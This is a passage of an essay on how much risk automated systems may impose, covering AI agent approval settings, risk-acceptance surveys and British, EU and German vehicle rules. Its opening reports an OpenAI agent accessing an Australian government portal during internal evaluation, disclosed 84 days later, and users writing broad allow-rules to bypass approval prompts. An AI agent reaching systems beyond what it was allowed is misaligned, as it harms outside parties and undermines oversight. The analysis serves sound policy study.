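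The government learned of the breach 84 days after it happened. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August but did not email Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until 10 September. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff first saw it the following afternoon. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department, calls both the timing and the method of disclosure "inadequate" and recommends that the government consider compulsory reporting with deadlines. In November the government announced plans for a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

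OpenAI both developed and operated this agent, so no customer had set its approval level. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises and says the access happened during internal training and evaluation. It ran the agent without the safeguards typical of its public models. Its later search for similar incidents covered billions of training and evaluation runs. One 20-second human check in each of a billion runs would cost about $330 million, so manual approval could not have been the main protection. OpenAI could have protected outsiders with automatic checks and limits on what the agent could reach, but only OpenAI could decide to use them. Services Australia had no say in those decisions and did not know about the access for almost three months.

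### How far the comparison with trucking goes

The pressure for output is much the same. Anthropic reports that company employees who adopted auto mode submit about 25 percent more code changes. Some of them were probably more productive already, but the figure still gives any employer a reason to want fewer interruptions. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* runs three or four sessions at once and checks them when he needs to. Just as a driver with an impossible schedule can't keep to the speed limit, nobody could approve every action in four sessions and still get much else done.

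Strict rules also lead people to evade them in both settings. Truck drivers entered false tyre sizes to get around speed limiters, and software users wrote allow-rules so broad that the approval prompts disappeared. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because the volume of requests was pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. Claude Code now ignores the broadest allow-rules while auto mode is on, but users can restore them by switching modes.

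A driver can't undo a collision, but when an agent overwrites a draft or breaks a test, a saved copy can usually fix the damage. The scale Anthropic used to grade harm reflects this, running from 0 for a reversible change on the user's own machine, through 7 for something like deleting records from a live database, to 10 for irreversible damage to a whole company. Most low-scoring actions need no approval, while an action that could leak private data may deserve several checks because a leak can't be undone. Physical injury is also rare, though it would be more likely with an agent working on hospital or power grid software.

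Users can often change the setting themselves, unlike a robotaxi passenger or a driver whose carrier has capped his truck's speed. This lets them apply what they know about a particular job. The engineer with four sessions goes back to reviewing each action when the agent's work affects other teams. Manual checks are sensible there because the people who would be harmed don't choose the setting. But unless the employer requires these checks, his colleagues depend on him choosing to do them. He also has less at stake than a truck driver, who could be hurt in a crash himself.

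## Studies of how much risk people accept

Whoever sets a truck's speed or an agent's approval rule decides how much risk to impose on people who have no say in it. One way to judge that decision is to compare the risk with those the same people accept elsewhere. Since the 1960s, researchers have tried to measure how much risk people accept, either by inferring it from what people and governments do (revealed preference) or by asking people directly (expressed preference). The results are often a ratio or a price per life, which makes them tempting to write into a regulation.

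### Reading preferences from existing risks

Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, started this line of research with *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). He assumed that society had learned by trial and error how to balance the risks and benefits of familiar technologies, so their death rates show how much risk people accept. He measured risk as the chance of death per hour of exposure, and benefit as either the money participants spend on an activity such as skiing or the amount a technology such as electricity adds to people's incomes.

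Starr concluded that people accept about a thousand times more risk from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones with similar benefits. He also found that acceptable risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so a technology that is twice as useful could be eight times as dangerous and still be accepted. For nuclear power, he based his standard on the conventional power stations of the day. He counted about four deaths a year from them for every million kilowatts of capacity, and treated this as the level of risk society had accepted in return for the power.

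But a death rate can persist without anybody approving of it, because people may not know about the risk or may have no way to avoid it. A miner who takes a dangerous job because there is no other work hasn't shown that he finds the danger acceptable. Today's rate of fatal truck crashes may partly reflect mileage pay, unrealistic schedules and long waits at warehouses, known as detention time, which few of the motorists who bear the risk have heard of. If a regulator treated that rate as acceptable to society, it would allow driverless trucks a level of risk that may come partly from pressures on human drivers.

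Another problem with the thousandfold gap is that voluntary risks differ from involuntary ones in other ways. In a 2013 survey of 30 activities, people's ratings of how voluntary a risk was had a correlation of 0.80 with their ratings of how much they could control it. Starr's comparison can't show which of the two matters. The result also depends on how one classifies an activity. A motorist on Interstate 45 chose to drive but not the speed of the truck behind him. By Starr's figures, classifying his risk as voluntary rather than involuntary would make a thousand times more of it acceptable.

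Liu, Wang and Vincent point out in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers* that Starr's approach implies people should accept automated cars as soon as they are as safe as ordinary cars, provided they offer at least the same benefits. Surveys by Liu and others suggest that people want automated cars to be much safer than that.

### The price of a higher speed limit

Some government decisions trade lives for speed more directly. In 1987 the US government let states raise the speed limit on rural interstates from 55 to 65 mph. *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life* (Ashenfelter and Greenstone, 2004) estimates that in the states that raised the limit, average speeds rose by about 2.5 mph, or 4 percent, and fatality rates by roughly 35 percent. These figures imply that drivers saved about 125,000 hours for each additional death.

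At the average hourly wage, 125,000 hours were worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars, or around $3 million today. The argument is that a state that raised its limit must have valued the time saved more than the lives lost, so it valued a life at $1.54 million at most. The figure comes from the 21 adopting states with complete data, according to the working-paper version, *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*. Ashenfelter and Greenstone also built a model to estimate the value itself, not just its maximum. Its estimates were generally lower but very imprecise.

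The exchange looks worse when both sides are measured in hours. A person who dies with 40 years left to live loses about 350,000 hours, so for each death, the drivers together gained little more than a third of the time the victim lost.

However, a 35 percent rise in deaths is surprisingly large for a 4 percent rise in speed. A common rule of thumb in road safety research is that deaths increase with the fourth power of average speed, which would mean a rise of about 17 percent. If that were the true effect, the states would have saved roughly 250,000 hours per death, and the upper limit would double. Ashenfelter and Greenstone put the sampling error alone at about a third of their estimate. In a later paper, *Estimating the Value of a Statistical Life*, they discussed how omitted variables and the selective publication of results can distort such estimates.

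I worry more about calling the result a preference. Legislators voted before anyone had measured the effect on deaths, and many may have expected a smaller effect or none, so their votes may not show how many deaths they were willing to accept. The method also treats the legislators' choice as the choice of the whole public, including residents who opposed the change.

Even so, the figure of one death per 125,000 hours saved shows what a regulator would permit if it adopted past behaviour as a standard. Two hundred driverless trucks that cover 45 million miles a year would save about 92,000 hours by driving at 75 mph instead of 65, which would justify 0.74 extra deaths a year. At the national rate, the same fleet would have about 0.8 fatal crashes a year, so the operator could nearly double its fatal crashes and stay within the tradeoff that the states accepted.

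The two cases also differ in who bears the risk. Most people who saved time under the 65 mph limit were on the road and shared the extra danger, but the operator of a driverless truck does not share the danger.

### Asking people about thirty risks

For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues gave 76 people a questionnaire about 30 activities and technologies, from skiing, smoking and vaccinations to motor vehicles and nuclear power. The participants were members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, in Oregon and some of their husbands.

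One group of participants scored each item's risk of death, giving 10 to the safest item and scoring the others in proportion, so a 20 meant twice the risk. The other group scored benefits to society in the same way. Everyone then judged whether each risk was too high, acceptable or lower than it needed to be, and by what factor it should change. The instructions defined an acceptable risk as one where more safety would not be worth its cost. Finally, participants rated each risk on nine characteristics, such as how new it was and how far people could control it.

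Participants said that the activity should be safer in half of the judgements, that its present risk was acceptable in 40 percent, and that the risk could be higher in 10 percent. This is direct evidence against Starr's assumption, at least for this group, since his method treats all of these risks as accepted. But Starr was partly right about benefits. After Fischhoff and colleagues adjusted each risk to the level that participants considered acceptable, more beneficial activities had somewhat higher risks. The correlations were modest, at 0.42 for participants who had scored risks and 0.31 for those who had scored benefits.

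The nine characteristics reduced to two dimensions. "Dread risk" was highest for hazards that people dread instinctively, that can kill many at once and are usually fatal. "Unknown risk" was highest for hazards that are new, involuntary, slow to take effect and poorly understood. Nuclear power scored high on both. In related work, experts rated nuclear power much less risky than lay people did, but rated surgery, swimming and X-rays riskier.

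Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study in 2013 with 75 Americans recruited online. The order in which people ranked the risks had hardly changed in 35 years, with a correlation of 0.83 between the two studies, but views on acceptability had changed a great deal. The 2013 participants said that an activity should be safer in only 26 percent of judgements, and that its risk was acceptable in 66 percent. Views may have changed because the 30 activities had become safer, as smoking rates and handgun deaths suggest, but the second sample was also more varied than the first.

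| Activity | Perceived risk | Perceived benefit | Times safer it would have to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handguns | 77 | 26 | 1.0–1.1 |
| Nuclear power | 64 | 58 | 2.5–2.7 |
| Police work | 54 | 61 | 12.4–14.7 |
| Motor vehicles | 50 | 60 | 4.7–7.9 |
| Commercial aviation | 34 | 51 | 0.7–0.8 |
| Skiing | 29 | 21 | 7.1–12.1 |

The last column gives two numbers, one from the group that scored benefits and one from the group that scored risks. A number below 1 means the activity could be riskier than it is and still be acceptable.

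Participants wanted a larger safety improvement in motor vehicles than in nuclear power, although they dreaded nuclear power far more. Dread helps explain how risky something seems, but here it did not determine how much safer people wanted it to be. The link between acceptable risk and benefit found in 1978 also disappeared in 2013, so a regulation based on it would have lacked support from the second sample.

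Some of the averages are hard to believe. Participants wanted skiing to be at least seven times safer, but mountain climbing only two to four times safer. A few people who typed very large numbers could have produced such results, since the groups had only 33 and 42 participants. Fox-Glassman and Weber interpret the figure of 1.0 for handguns as acceptance, but participants probably disagreed with each other. It may be an average of some people who wanted handguns to be far safer and others who would have tolerated more risk.

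### How safe a self-driving car would have to be

A passenger in an automated car has little control over a new technology, so we would expect from this research that people want it to be safer than ordinary driving. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, tried to measure how much safer. They surveyed 499 residents of Tianjin, a large Chinese city, whom interviewers approached in places such as parks, bus stations and shopping malls. Insurance Journal (2018) describes this as a convenience sample, meaning the researchers surveyed people they could easily reach.

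The researchers randomly gave half of the survey's respondents questions about human-driven vehicles and the other half questions about self-driving ones, so nobody had to say how many times safer a self-driving car should be. Each question described a level of risk, such as one road death a year for every 10,000 people, and respondents could answer "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept". The researchers counted the last two answers as acceptance and fitted a curve to show how acceptance fell as the risk rose. From this they read off the risk that a given share of each group would accept.

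Half of the respondents accepted human driving if it killed about one person in 480,000 a year. For self-driving vehicles, the risk had to fall to one in 2 million, 4.2 times lower. Averaged over different levels of acceptance, the ratio for deaths was between four and five. In the interview *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, the researchers said a single survey was not conclusive. Liu, Wang and Vincent then put similar questions to 549 people in South Korea.

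| How many times safer than human driving | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with property damage only | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Crashes with injuries | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Crashes with deaths | 5.5 | 4.7 |

One strength of the design is that each respondent saw only one kind of vehicle, so respondents could not exaggerate the difference between the two kinds to make a point. In China, the results were also similar when the questions gave the risk per kilometre travelled. But people struggle to tell tiny probabilities apart, and a respondent may not have felt differently about one death in 100,000 and one in a million.

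The bigger difficulty is that people take risks they call unacceptable. The World Health Organization estimates that road crashes kill about one person in 5,300 a year in China. Human driving would have to become 90 times safer before half of the Tianjin respondents called it acceptable, and self-driving vehicles would have to be 376 times safer than traffic is now. Yet people in Tianjin still travel by road. Liu and colleagues argue that people tolerate a higher risk than they call acceptable because they need to travel. That is reasonable, but it means the surveys don't measure how much risk people will tolerate. The ratio of four or five is meaningful only if respondents understated the risk they would tolerate by about the same factor for both kinds of vehicle.

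Liu and colleagues tested the ratio with another group of 120 South Koreans, who imagined riding in a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average human driver. They rated the acceptability of the risk at an average of 4.61 on a ten-point scale, almost the same as the 4.62 an earlier group gave an ordinary taxi. The average had been 4.01 for a self-driving taxi that was only as safe as a human driver. Liu and colleagues say the result confirms their ratio. A fivefold improvement was probably enough for these participants, who were about 20 years old on average, but the study doesn't show that they needed one that large, because it didn't test a taxi that was two or three times as safe.

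### Drivers who think they are better than average

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) reported a nationally representative survey of Americans with 1,745 usable responses. Half of the participants said how much safer than the average driver a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in one. The other half answered the same question about a human driver for Uber or Lyft. Only 11 percent would ride in a self-driving car that was 10 percent safer than average.

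Participants also estimated what share of crashes would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and the median answer was 66 percent. Those who rated their own driving highest demanded the safest cars. This is logical, since someone who believes he is three times as safe as the average driver would expect to be in more danger in a car that is only slightly better than average.

The 66 percent figure exaggerates the error a little. A minority of drivers cause a large share of crashes, so most people can truthfully say that they crash less often than average. The scale also gave people no way to say they were worse than average. Shariff and colleagues dealt with both problems in a second survey, which asked 896 people to rank themselves against other drivers. Only half of drivers can be in the safer half, but the median participant claimed to be safer than 76 percent of other drivers. This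 survey also found that people demanded more safety from a self-driving car than from a human taxi driver, except at the lowest levels of safety.

The second survey's wording was confusing, though. The survey explained safety with an example about the lifetime risk of dying in a crash, then asked participants to give their answer as a rank among drivers. A car that is safer than 75 percent of drivers is not necessarily 75 percent safer than the average driver, and some participants must have mixed up the two.

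In a third study, Shariff and colleagues tested whether overconfidence causes the high demands. They told about half of 1,925 online participants that most people overrate themselves. Those participants lowered their own ranking from 73 to 61 and became more willing to ride with less exceptional human drivers. Their demands of self-driving cars hardly changed, so overconfidence can't be the main explanation. The correlation in the first two surveys might exist partly because some people choose high numbers on any slider.

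Shariff and colleagues suggest that people may also judge self-driving cars harshly because manufacturers promote the cars as a way to save lives. People seem to react more strongly to harm caused by a product meant to protect them. In experiments by Koehler and Gershoff (2003), people wanted heavier damages when a smoke alarm caused a fire than when a refrigerator did. They also preferred a vaccine that failed 2 percent of the time to one that failed 1 percent of the time but had a 0.01 percent chance of causing harm itself. The second vaccine leads to fewer bad outcomes, so it is the better choice unless the harm it causes is much worse than the disease.

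People can have good reasons to reject a self-driving car that is only slightly safer than the average driver. A careful, sober driver who never uses his phone may well be safer than a car that is 10 percent safer than average, because the average includes drunk drivers. People may also doubt a company's safety figures, even when a survey tells them to assume the figures are true. In two experiments by Liu and colleagues, lower trust in the car's driving accounted for much of people's lower acceptance of its risk, but fear did not. The experiments measured trust and acceptance at the same time, so they can't prove that one caused the other.

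### What it costs to wait

Requiring automated cars to be much safer than human drivers could lead to more deaths if it delays cars that are already somewhat safer. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, made this argument in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared allowing automated cars once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. In the long term, waiting did not reduce deaths under any of the conditions they explored, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

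RAND ran the comparison for 500 scenarios, but they share a structure, so their number may make the conclusion sound more robust than it is. According to RAND's documentation, the user supplies assumptions about how fast people will adopt the cars and how fast the cars will improve, and the model calculates the resulting deaths.

A simpler calculation shows which assumptions matter most. If people drive as far as before and human driving would kill 40,000 Americans a year, the lives saved each year equal 40,000 times the share of miles that automated cars drive, times the proportional reduction in risk on those miles.

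| Stage | Share of miles | Reduction in risk | Lives saved per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20% | 10% | 800 |
| Middle | 50% | 50% | 10,000 |
| Late | 80% | 90% | 28,800 |

Cars that are 10 percent safer save few lives directly. Almost all of the benefit comes later, so the case for introducing them early depends on whether doing so brings that benefit sooner. Kalra and Groves expect it to, because engineers can use data from cars on the road to improve them. If early introduction brings the later benefit forward by a year, it saves tens of thousands of lives.

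By the same arithmetic, if early crashes turned the public against the technology and delayed the late stage by a year, the loss would equal about 36 years of the early savings. This is Liu and colleagues' main objection, and some evidence supports it. Shariff and colleagues cite polls by AAA, an American motoring organisation, in which the share of people too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63 percent in October 2017 to 73 percent in April 2018. Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg between the two polls. Nobody knows how long such an effect lasts or how much it slows adoption, and RAND itself calls the forces involved "deeply uncertain".

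It is also hard to tell whether a driverless car is 10 percent safer than a human driver. At the US rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, reliably detecting a 10 percent reduction in deaths would require around 50 billion miles of driving, more than 180 times the distance that Waymo's driverless cars have covered. A regulator who applied the 10 percent rule might therefore allow cars that were slightly deadlier than human drivers.

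Kalra and Groves make a good case against waiting until self-driving cars are nearly perfect. A car that is clearly safer than human drivers prevents deaths from the day it replaces them, so delaying it leads to deaths, even though nobody can identify the people who would have been saved. Their case for accepting cars that are barely safer than the average human driver is much weaker.

The argument also concerns when to allow automated vehicles, which is a separate choice from how they should drive. An operator whose cars are already on the road can't use it to defend a faster setting, because a slower one would save more lives without delaying deployment. The exception would be a setting so slow that customers went back to driving themselves. Ludwick's claim that Waymo needed more assertive cars to expand in San Francisco relies on this exception, and it would need evidence that the old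 driving style was keeping riders away.

### From survey answers to limits

A regulator could require automated cars to be as many times safer than human drivers as people say they want. Waymo would meet this requirement easily. In Waymo's comparison, human drivers have 5.6 times as many injury crashes per mile as its cars, while the South Korean survey implies a required ratio of 4.0 for injuries and the Chinese survey implies 2.4. Waymo could therefore make its cars so assertive that injury crashes rose by 41 percent under the South Korean ratio, or more than doubled under the Chinese one. Respondents said how safe a new technology should be before they would accept it, and few would have agreed that a company could give up any safety beyond that to finish trips sooner.

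Attitudes also change with experience. Hardly any of the respondents in these surveys had used the technology they were asked about. Many Californians now ride in Waymos, and some regular passengers, like Jennifer Jeffries, have come to think better of them. A limit based on surveys from 2018 would reflect the fears of people who had read about Herzberg's death but never ridden in such a car. A limit that followed opinion, though, would loosen as people got used to the risk, even if the cars had become no safer.

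Most of the questions also took the passenger's point of view. Shariff and colleagues asked how safe a car must be before someone would ride in it, which is useful to a company that wants customers. The answers are little help in judging what a cyclist would accept from a car he never chose to ride in, and the question can't be asked about a driverless truck with nobody aboard. The Tianjin survey comes closer because it covered deaths in the whole population, but it did not separate passengers from third parties. The distinction matters because people seem to care who bears a risk as well as how large it is. In later studies that Fox-Glassman and Weber review, an unequal distribution of risks and benefits was one of the features that made up dread.

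None of these surveys included a question about who should decide. The 1978 questionnaire came closest. Its instructions compared the task to voting on laws about nuclear power, handguns or highway safety, and described legislation as the response to an unacceptable risk, so participants answered as citizens rather than customers. But the questionnaire treated the legislature as the decision-maker and didn't offer a company, a regulator or the people exposed to the risk as alternatives. Similarly, Liu and colleagues asked whether people trusted a car's driving, but not whether they trusted its operator to choose how it drives.

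A person could easily accept a car's level of risk but object to who controls it. Someone might accept a car twice as safe as a human driver if a public body had chosen that standard, but object to a car five times as safe if its operator could change the settings overnight. A survey could test this by describing the same following distance or top speed to everyone and varying who had set it. It could also tell respondents how much time the setting saves and who gets that time, which the surveys about automated cars left out.

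Regulators would still have to decide how to use the results of even a perfect survey. An average can hide a minority who face most of the danger, and whether those people must consent is an ethical question. Cole and Withey (1981), in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, doubted that researchers could identify a level of risk that society as a whole accepts. Shariff and colleagues warn policymakers not to adopt the public's less rational biases, but also think that policy must account for them. Liu and colleagues, who went furthest in turning attitudes into a ratio, conclude that setting the acceptable level of risk is "a political matter" and say that their model is not meant for immediate use in regulation.

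## Official limits on risk, from British factories to automated vehicles

Governments have had to decide how much risk to allow without waiting for better surveys. Since 1988, Britain has published limits on the yearly risk of death from industrial work. For automated vehicles, the authorities in Britain, the EU, Germany and the UN mostly compare the vehicle with a human driver instead of setting a limit. These rules can keep the most dangerous vehicles off the road, but an operator whose vehicles are safer than the minimum can usually trade some of the extra safety for speed.

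### Britain's three bands of risk

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, sorts risks into three bands by how likely they are to kill a given person in a year. It describes the bands in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001).

| Band | Yearly risk of death, workers | Yearly risk of death, public | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | The activity must become safer or stop, barring exceptional reasons |
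| Tolerable | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million | It may continue if the risk is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | HSE does not usually ask for more |

In this scheme, a tolerable risk is one that people put up with to get a benefit, as long as someone controls it and keeps reducing it where practicable. An acceptable risk is one that people take more or less as it is.

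HSE calls the numbers guidelines, not rigid benchmarks, and admits that they "rarely bite". In 1999–2000, about 1 in 13,000 workers in farming, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing) and 1 in 21,000 in construction died at work, so death rates even in dangerous industries were far below the limit for workers.

The duty to keep reducing the risk has more legal force than the numbers, and its meaning comes from a coal mine case. A 1911 law required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every underground travelling road, according to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a summary of the case by the legal charity CASCAIDr. An owner who failed could escape liability only by proving that it had not been "reasonably practicable" to comply. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), Lord Justice Asquith held that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed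 to avert it. The owner is excused only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

This test is stricter than a comparison of costs and benefits. In 2001 HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million. Suppose a machine guard would cut the yearly risk of death for each of 50 workers by 1 in 10,000. It would prevent 0.005 deaths a year, a benefit worth £5,000. An employer who only compared costs and benefits would not pay £8,000 a year for the guard. Under the British test, the employer would probably have to buy it, though not if it cost £500,000. HSE also expects employers to spend proportionately more when the risk is close to the limit.

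### How HSE chose the numbers

The limits began with nuclear power. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led a public inquiry into a planned reactor at Sizewell, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk, and said they should be based on public opinion. In response, HSE published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), written by a working group of officials and outside experts under its director general. HSE invited and published public comments, a second nuclear inquiry examined the document, and HSE issued a revised version in 1992.

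HSE based the limit for workers on the risks they already faced. A yearly risk of about 1 in 1,000 was the most that any large group ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and some small groups, such as divers and helicopter pilots, faced more. This approach relies on revealed preferences and has the same weakness as Starr's method.

HSE said it seemed clear that the limit for the public should be at least ten times lower. Workers know the risks of their jobs and have some choice about taking them, whereas a plant's neighbours can't choose whether to be exposed, and some are especially vulnerable. By this reasoning, the looser limit would apply to a truck driver and the stricter one to everyone else on the road, so a driverless truck would have nobody aboard under the looser limit.

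But the reasons for protecting the public more don't explain why their limit should be ten times stricter, rather than five or fifty. HSE remarked that the resulting figure happened to equal the average risk of dying in traffic, at a time when over 5,000 people a year died on British roads. Fewer than 2,000 a year die now, so a limit tied to traffic deaths would be much stricter today. The lower boundary, one in a million, was roughly the yearly risk of being electrocuted at home, which HSE judged too small to change how people behave.

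The second inquiry, led by Michael Barnes, proposed tighter figures. HSE accepted his figure of 1 in 100,000 for the public as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, because new stations could achieve it, but kept 1 in 10,000 as the general limit. It rejected his average of 1 in 5,000 for a plant's workers as a standard, because the average would depend on whether contractors and staff who never went near radiation were counted. A vehicle operator could similarly improve its average by adding easy miles.

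HSE wrote in the same document that the people who bear a risk, not only experts, should judge whether it is tolerable. In practice, its own officials and advisers chose the numbers, but they did so publicly and gave their reasons. Uber was less open about its braking delay, and Aurora has been less open about its trucks' following distance.

### American roads by the British standard

About 40,000 of the roughly 340 million people in the United States die on the roads each year. That is an average risk of about 1.2 in 10,000 a year, slightly above the most that HSE would let a factory impose on its neighbours.

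HSE's limit applies to the risk from a single large plant, while the road figure adds up the risks created by everyone who drives, so the comparison doesn't show that American driving is unacceptable under British rules. Many of the dead were driving, and some were drunk or speeding. The average is also a poor guide to any one person's risk, because someone who drives 30,000 miles a year faces far more risk than someone who seldom travels. And since HSE checked its limit against the risk of British traffic, it is not surprising that the risk of another country's traffic is close to it.

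The comparison does show that "no worse than human drivers" is a lenient standard for an industrial risk. Companies that replace human drivers often treat the current death rate as a neutral starting point, but a chemical plant that exposed each of its neighbours to the same risk would have to become safer or close.

Trucks alone are a closer parallel, because most of the people killed in truck crashes are outside the truck. Crashes involving combination trucks kill about 2,800 occupants of other vehicles a year, or roughly 8 per million Americans. That is a twelfth of HSE's limit for the public but eight times the level it treats as broadly acceptable. HSE would class the risk as tolerable, so truck operators would have to keep reducing it until the next measure cost grossly more than it was worth.

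### What the limits would ask of a trucking company

An operator of driverless trucks could run them at almost any speed and stay within the British limits. At the national rate, 200 trucks would have about 0.8 fatal crashes a year. If a million people regularly drove on the same roads, and each crash killed one of them, each person's risk would be 0.8 in a million a year. If a faster setting doubled the number of crashes, the risk would rise to 1.6 in a million, about a sixtieth of the limit. The limit protects a person who lives beside one dangerous plant much better than it protects a million people who each face a small risk from a fleet.

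HSE has a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. It treats the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if an accident killing 50 or more people is expected there more than once in 5,000 years. This limit wouldn't restrict the trucks either, because they would kill people one or two at a time.

The duty to reduce risk might require the operator to slow the 200 trucks from 75 mph to 65. That would cost about 92,000 hours a year, or $9.2 million if an hour is worth $100, and HSE counts lost productivity as a cost. If the lower speed prevented 0.8 deaths a year, each would cost $11.5 million to prevent, about four times the value HSE put on a life in 2001, converted to today's dollars. HSE named no multiple at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, so an inspector and the operator could disagree about whether the trucks must slow down. Fuel savings and avoided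 injuries would strengthen the inspector's case, and under *Edwards* the burden of proof would fall on the operator.

HSE also starts from established good practice, whatever the calculated risk. If good practice requires a guard on a machine, the machine must have one even when a worker uses it for only a few minutes. A rule like this would suit following distances and brake inspections, but it is harder to apply to a new technology, for which nobody has yet established good practice.

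### Britain's careful and competent driver

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles designed to ensure that automated vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and that Britain's roads are safer with them than without.

The Law Commissions, the bodies that advise on law reform in England and Wales and in Scotland, had consulted on three possible standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes a crash, or safer overall than the average driver. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), everyone who responded agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general but disagreed about how much safer. The Law Commissions therefore recommended that the law require the transport secretary to publish a standard. Under this arrangement, a politician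 who answers to Parliament would make the choice, rather than engineers or manufacturers.

The department published ten draft principles on 17 June 2026. It set the standard at that of a careful and competent driver, which is stricter than matching the average driver, although the Act would have allowed a higher one. The consultation ran until 9 September, and BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, reports that the government will put the final version to Parliament for approval in 2027.

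The department rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Early fleets will be too small to prove that they have met one, collision records are unreliable in some areas, and the figures would be available only after the minister had authorised the vehicle. The draft instead describes how vehicles should behave. They should obey speed limits, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather, act in ways that other road users understand, and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users".

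Tesla's Mad Max profile would break the first of these rules if it went over the speed limit in a self-driving vehicle. Waymo's more assertive style probably wouldn't break any of them, and Waymo could argue that this style makes its cars easier to predict. The draft calls for "safe margins" but gives no distances. The company would still decide how long to wait for a pedestrian, how closely to follow and how much rain is too much, within whatever the authorities accept as careful driving.

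The average gives an operator even more room. Suppose that careful and competent drivers have half as many injury crashes as average drivers. By Waymo's own American figures, its cars could then have nearly three times as many injury crashes as they do now and still match those careful and competent drivers. The Act requires ministers to report each year on how automated vehicles perform, but the report might not show such a decline in safety unless it compared software versions.

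### One death in ten million hours

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out how fully automated vehicles obtain approval for sale. The Commission made it under a law that the European Parliament and the member states had already passed. As adopted, the regulation gave one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative criterion, which manufacturers could consider but didn't have to meet. The Commission has since amended the regulation, and the current consolidated text dates from March 2026.

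*Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024) quotes the binding rule that the manufacturer "shall define the acceptance criteria" for the risk that remains. The manufacturer can therefore use a different measure from the indicative one, but it must still satisfy the approval authority that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk. The paper adds that nobody has specified a reasonable level of risk for automated driving. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) explains that the regulation treats a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than in a competently and carefully driven ordinary vehicle.

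Comparing the EU figure with human driving requires converting hours into miles, and the result depends on speed. The table uses human drivers' death rates of one per 74 million miles in the United States and one per 192 million in the United Kingdom, from *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024).

| Average speed | Miles per death at the EU figure | Compared with US drivers | Compared with UK drivers |
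|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mph | 150 million | 2.0 times as safe | 0.8 times as safe |
| 30 mph | 300 million | 4.1 times as safe | 1.6 times as safe |
| 65 mph | 650 million | 8.8 times as safe | 3.4 times as safe |

At 30 mph, a vehicle that met the figure would be about four times as safe as American drivers, which is the improvement people in Liu's surveys wanted. A slow city shuttle in Britain could meet the figure and still be more dangerous per mile than the average driver. The last row makes the figure look stricter than it is, because the human rates cover every kind of road and motorways are much safer per mile than most.

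Limiting risk per hour also changes the incentive to hurry. A 520-mile truck trip takes 13 percent less time at 75 mph than at 65, so the faster trip is allowed 13 percent less risk. A limit per mile would allow both trips the same risk. But under an hourly limit, a robotaxi that drives slowly around an empty district while waiting for a customer accumulates safe hours, which its operator could use to offset faster driving elsewhere.

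No manufacturer could prove before launch that its vehicles met the figure. Demonstrating this with 95 percent confidence would take about 30 million hours of driving without a death, roughly twice as many hours as Waymo's driverless cars have driven if they average 20 mph. Approval therefore has to depend on simulations, track tests and the manufacturer's safety case, and the figure serves mainly as a target for engineers.

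### Germany's positive risk balance and the UN rules

Germany's best-known test came from an ethics commission that reported to the transport ministry in 2017. Under the commission's second rule, which Koopman and Widen quote, licensing automated vehicles is justifiable only if it promises less harm than human driving, "in other words a positive balance of risks". If the balance is positive, the third rule allows technically unavoidable risks. Engineers now call the test positive risk balance, and Koopman and Widen say the German car industry has used it as its guiding principle.

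The German regulation that implements the country's automated driving acts is binding, unlike an ethics commission's advice, but it is less clear about how safe a vehicle must be. Nolte and colleagues found that one clause requires a vehicle to be about as safe as local traffic, while another requires tests that can show it is safer than human-driven vehicles. A third provides for withdrawing the permit if danger to life can't be ruled out, which would ban every vehicle if taken literally. The regulation also forbids automated vehicles from holding up traffic, so an operator could cite it as a reason to drive faster.

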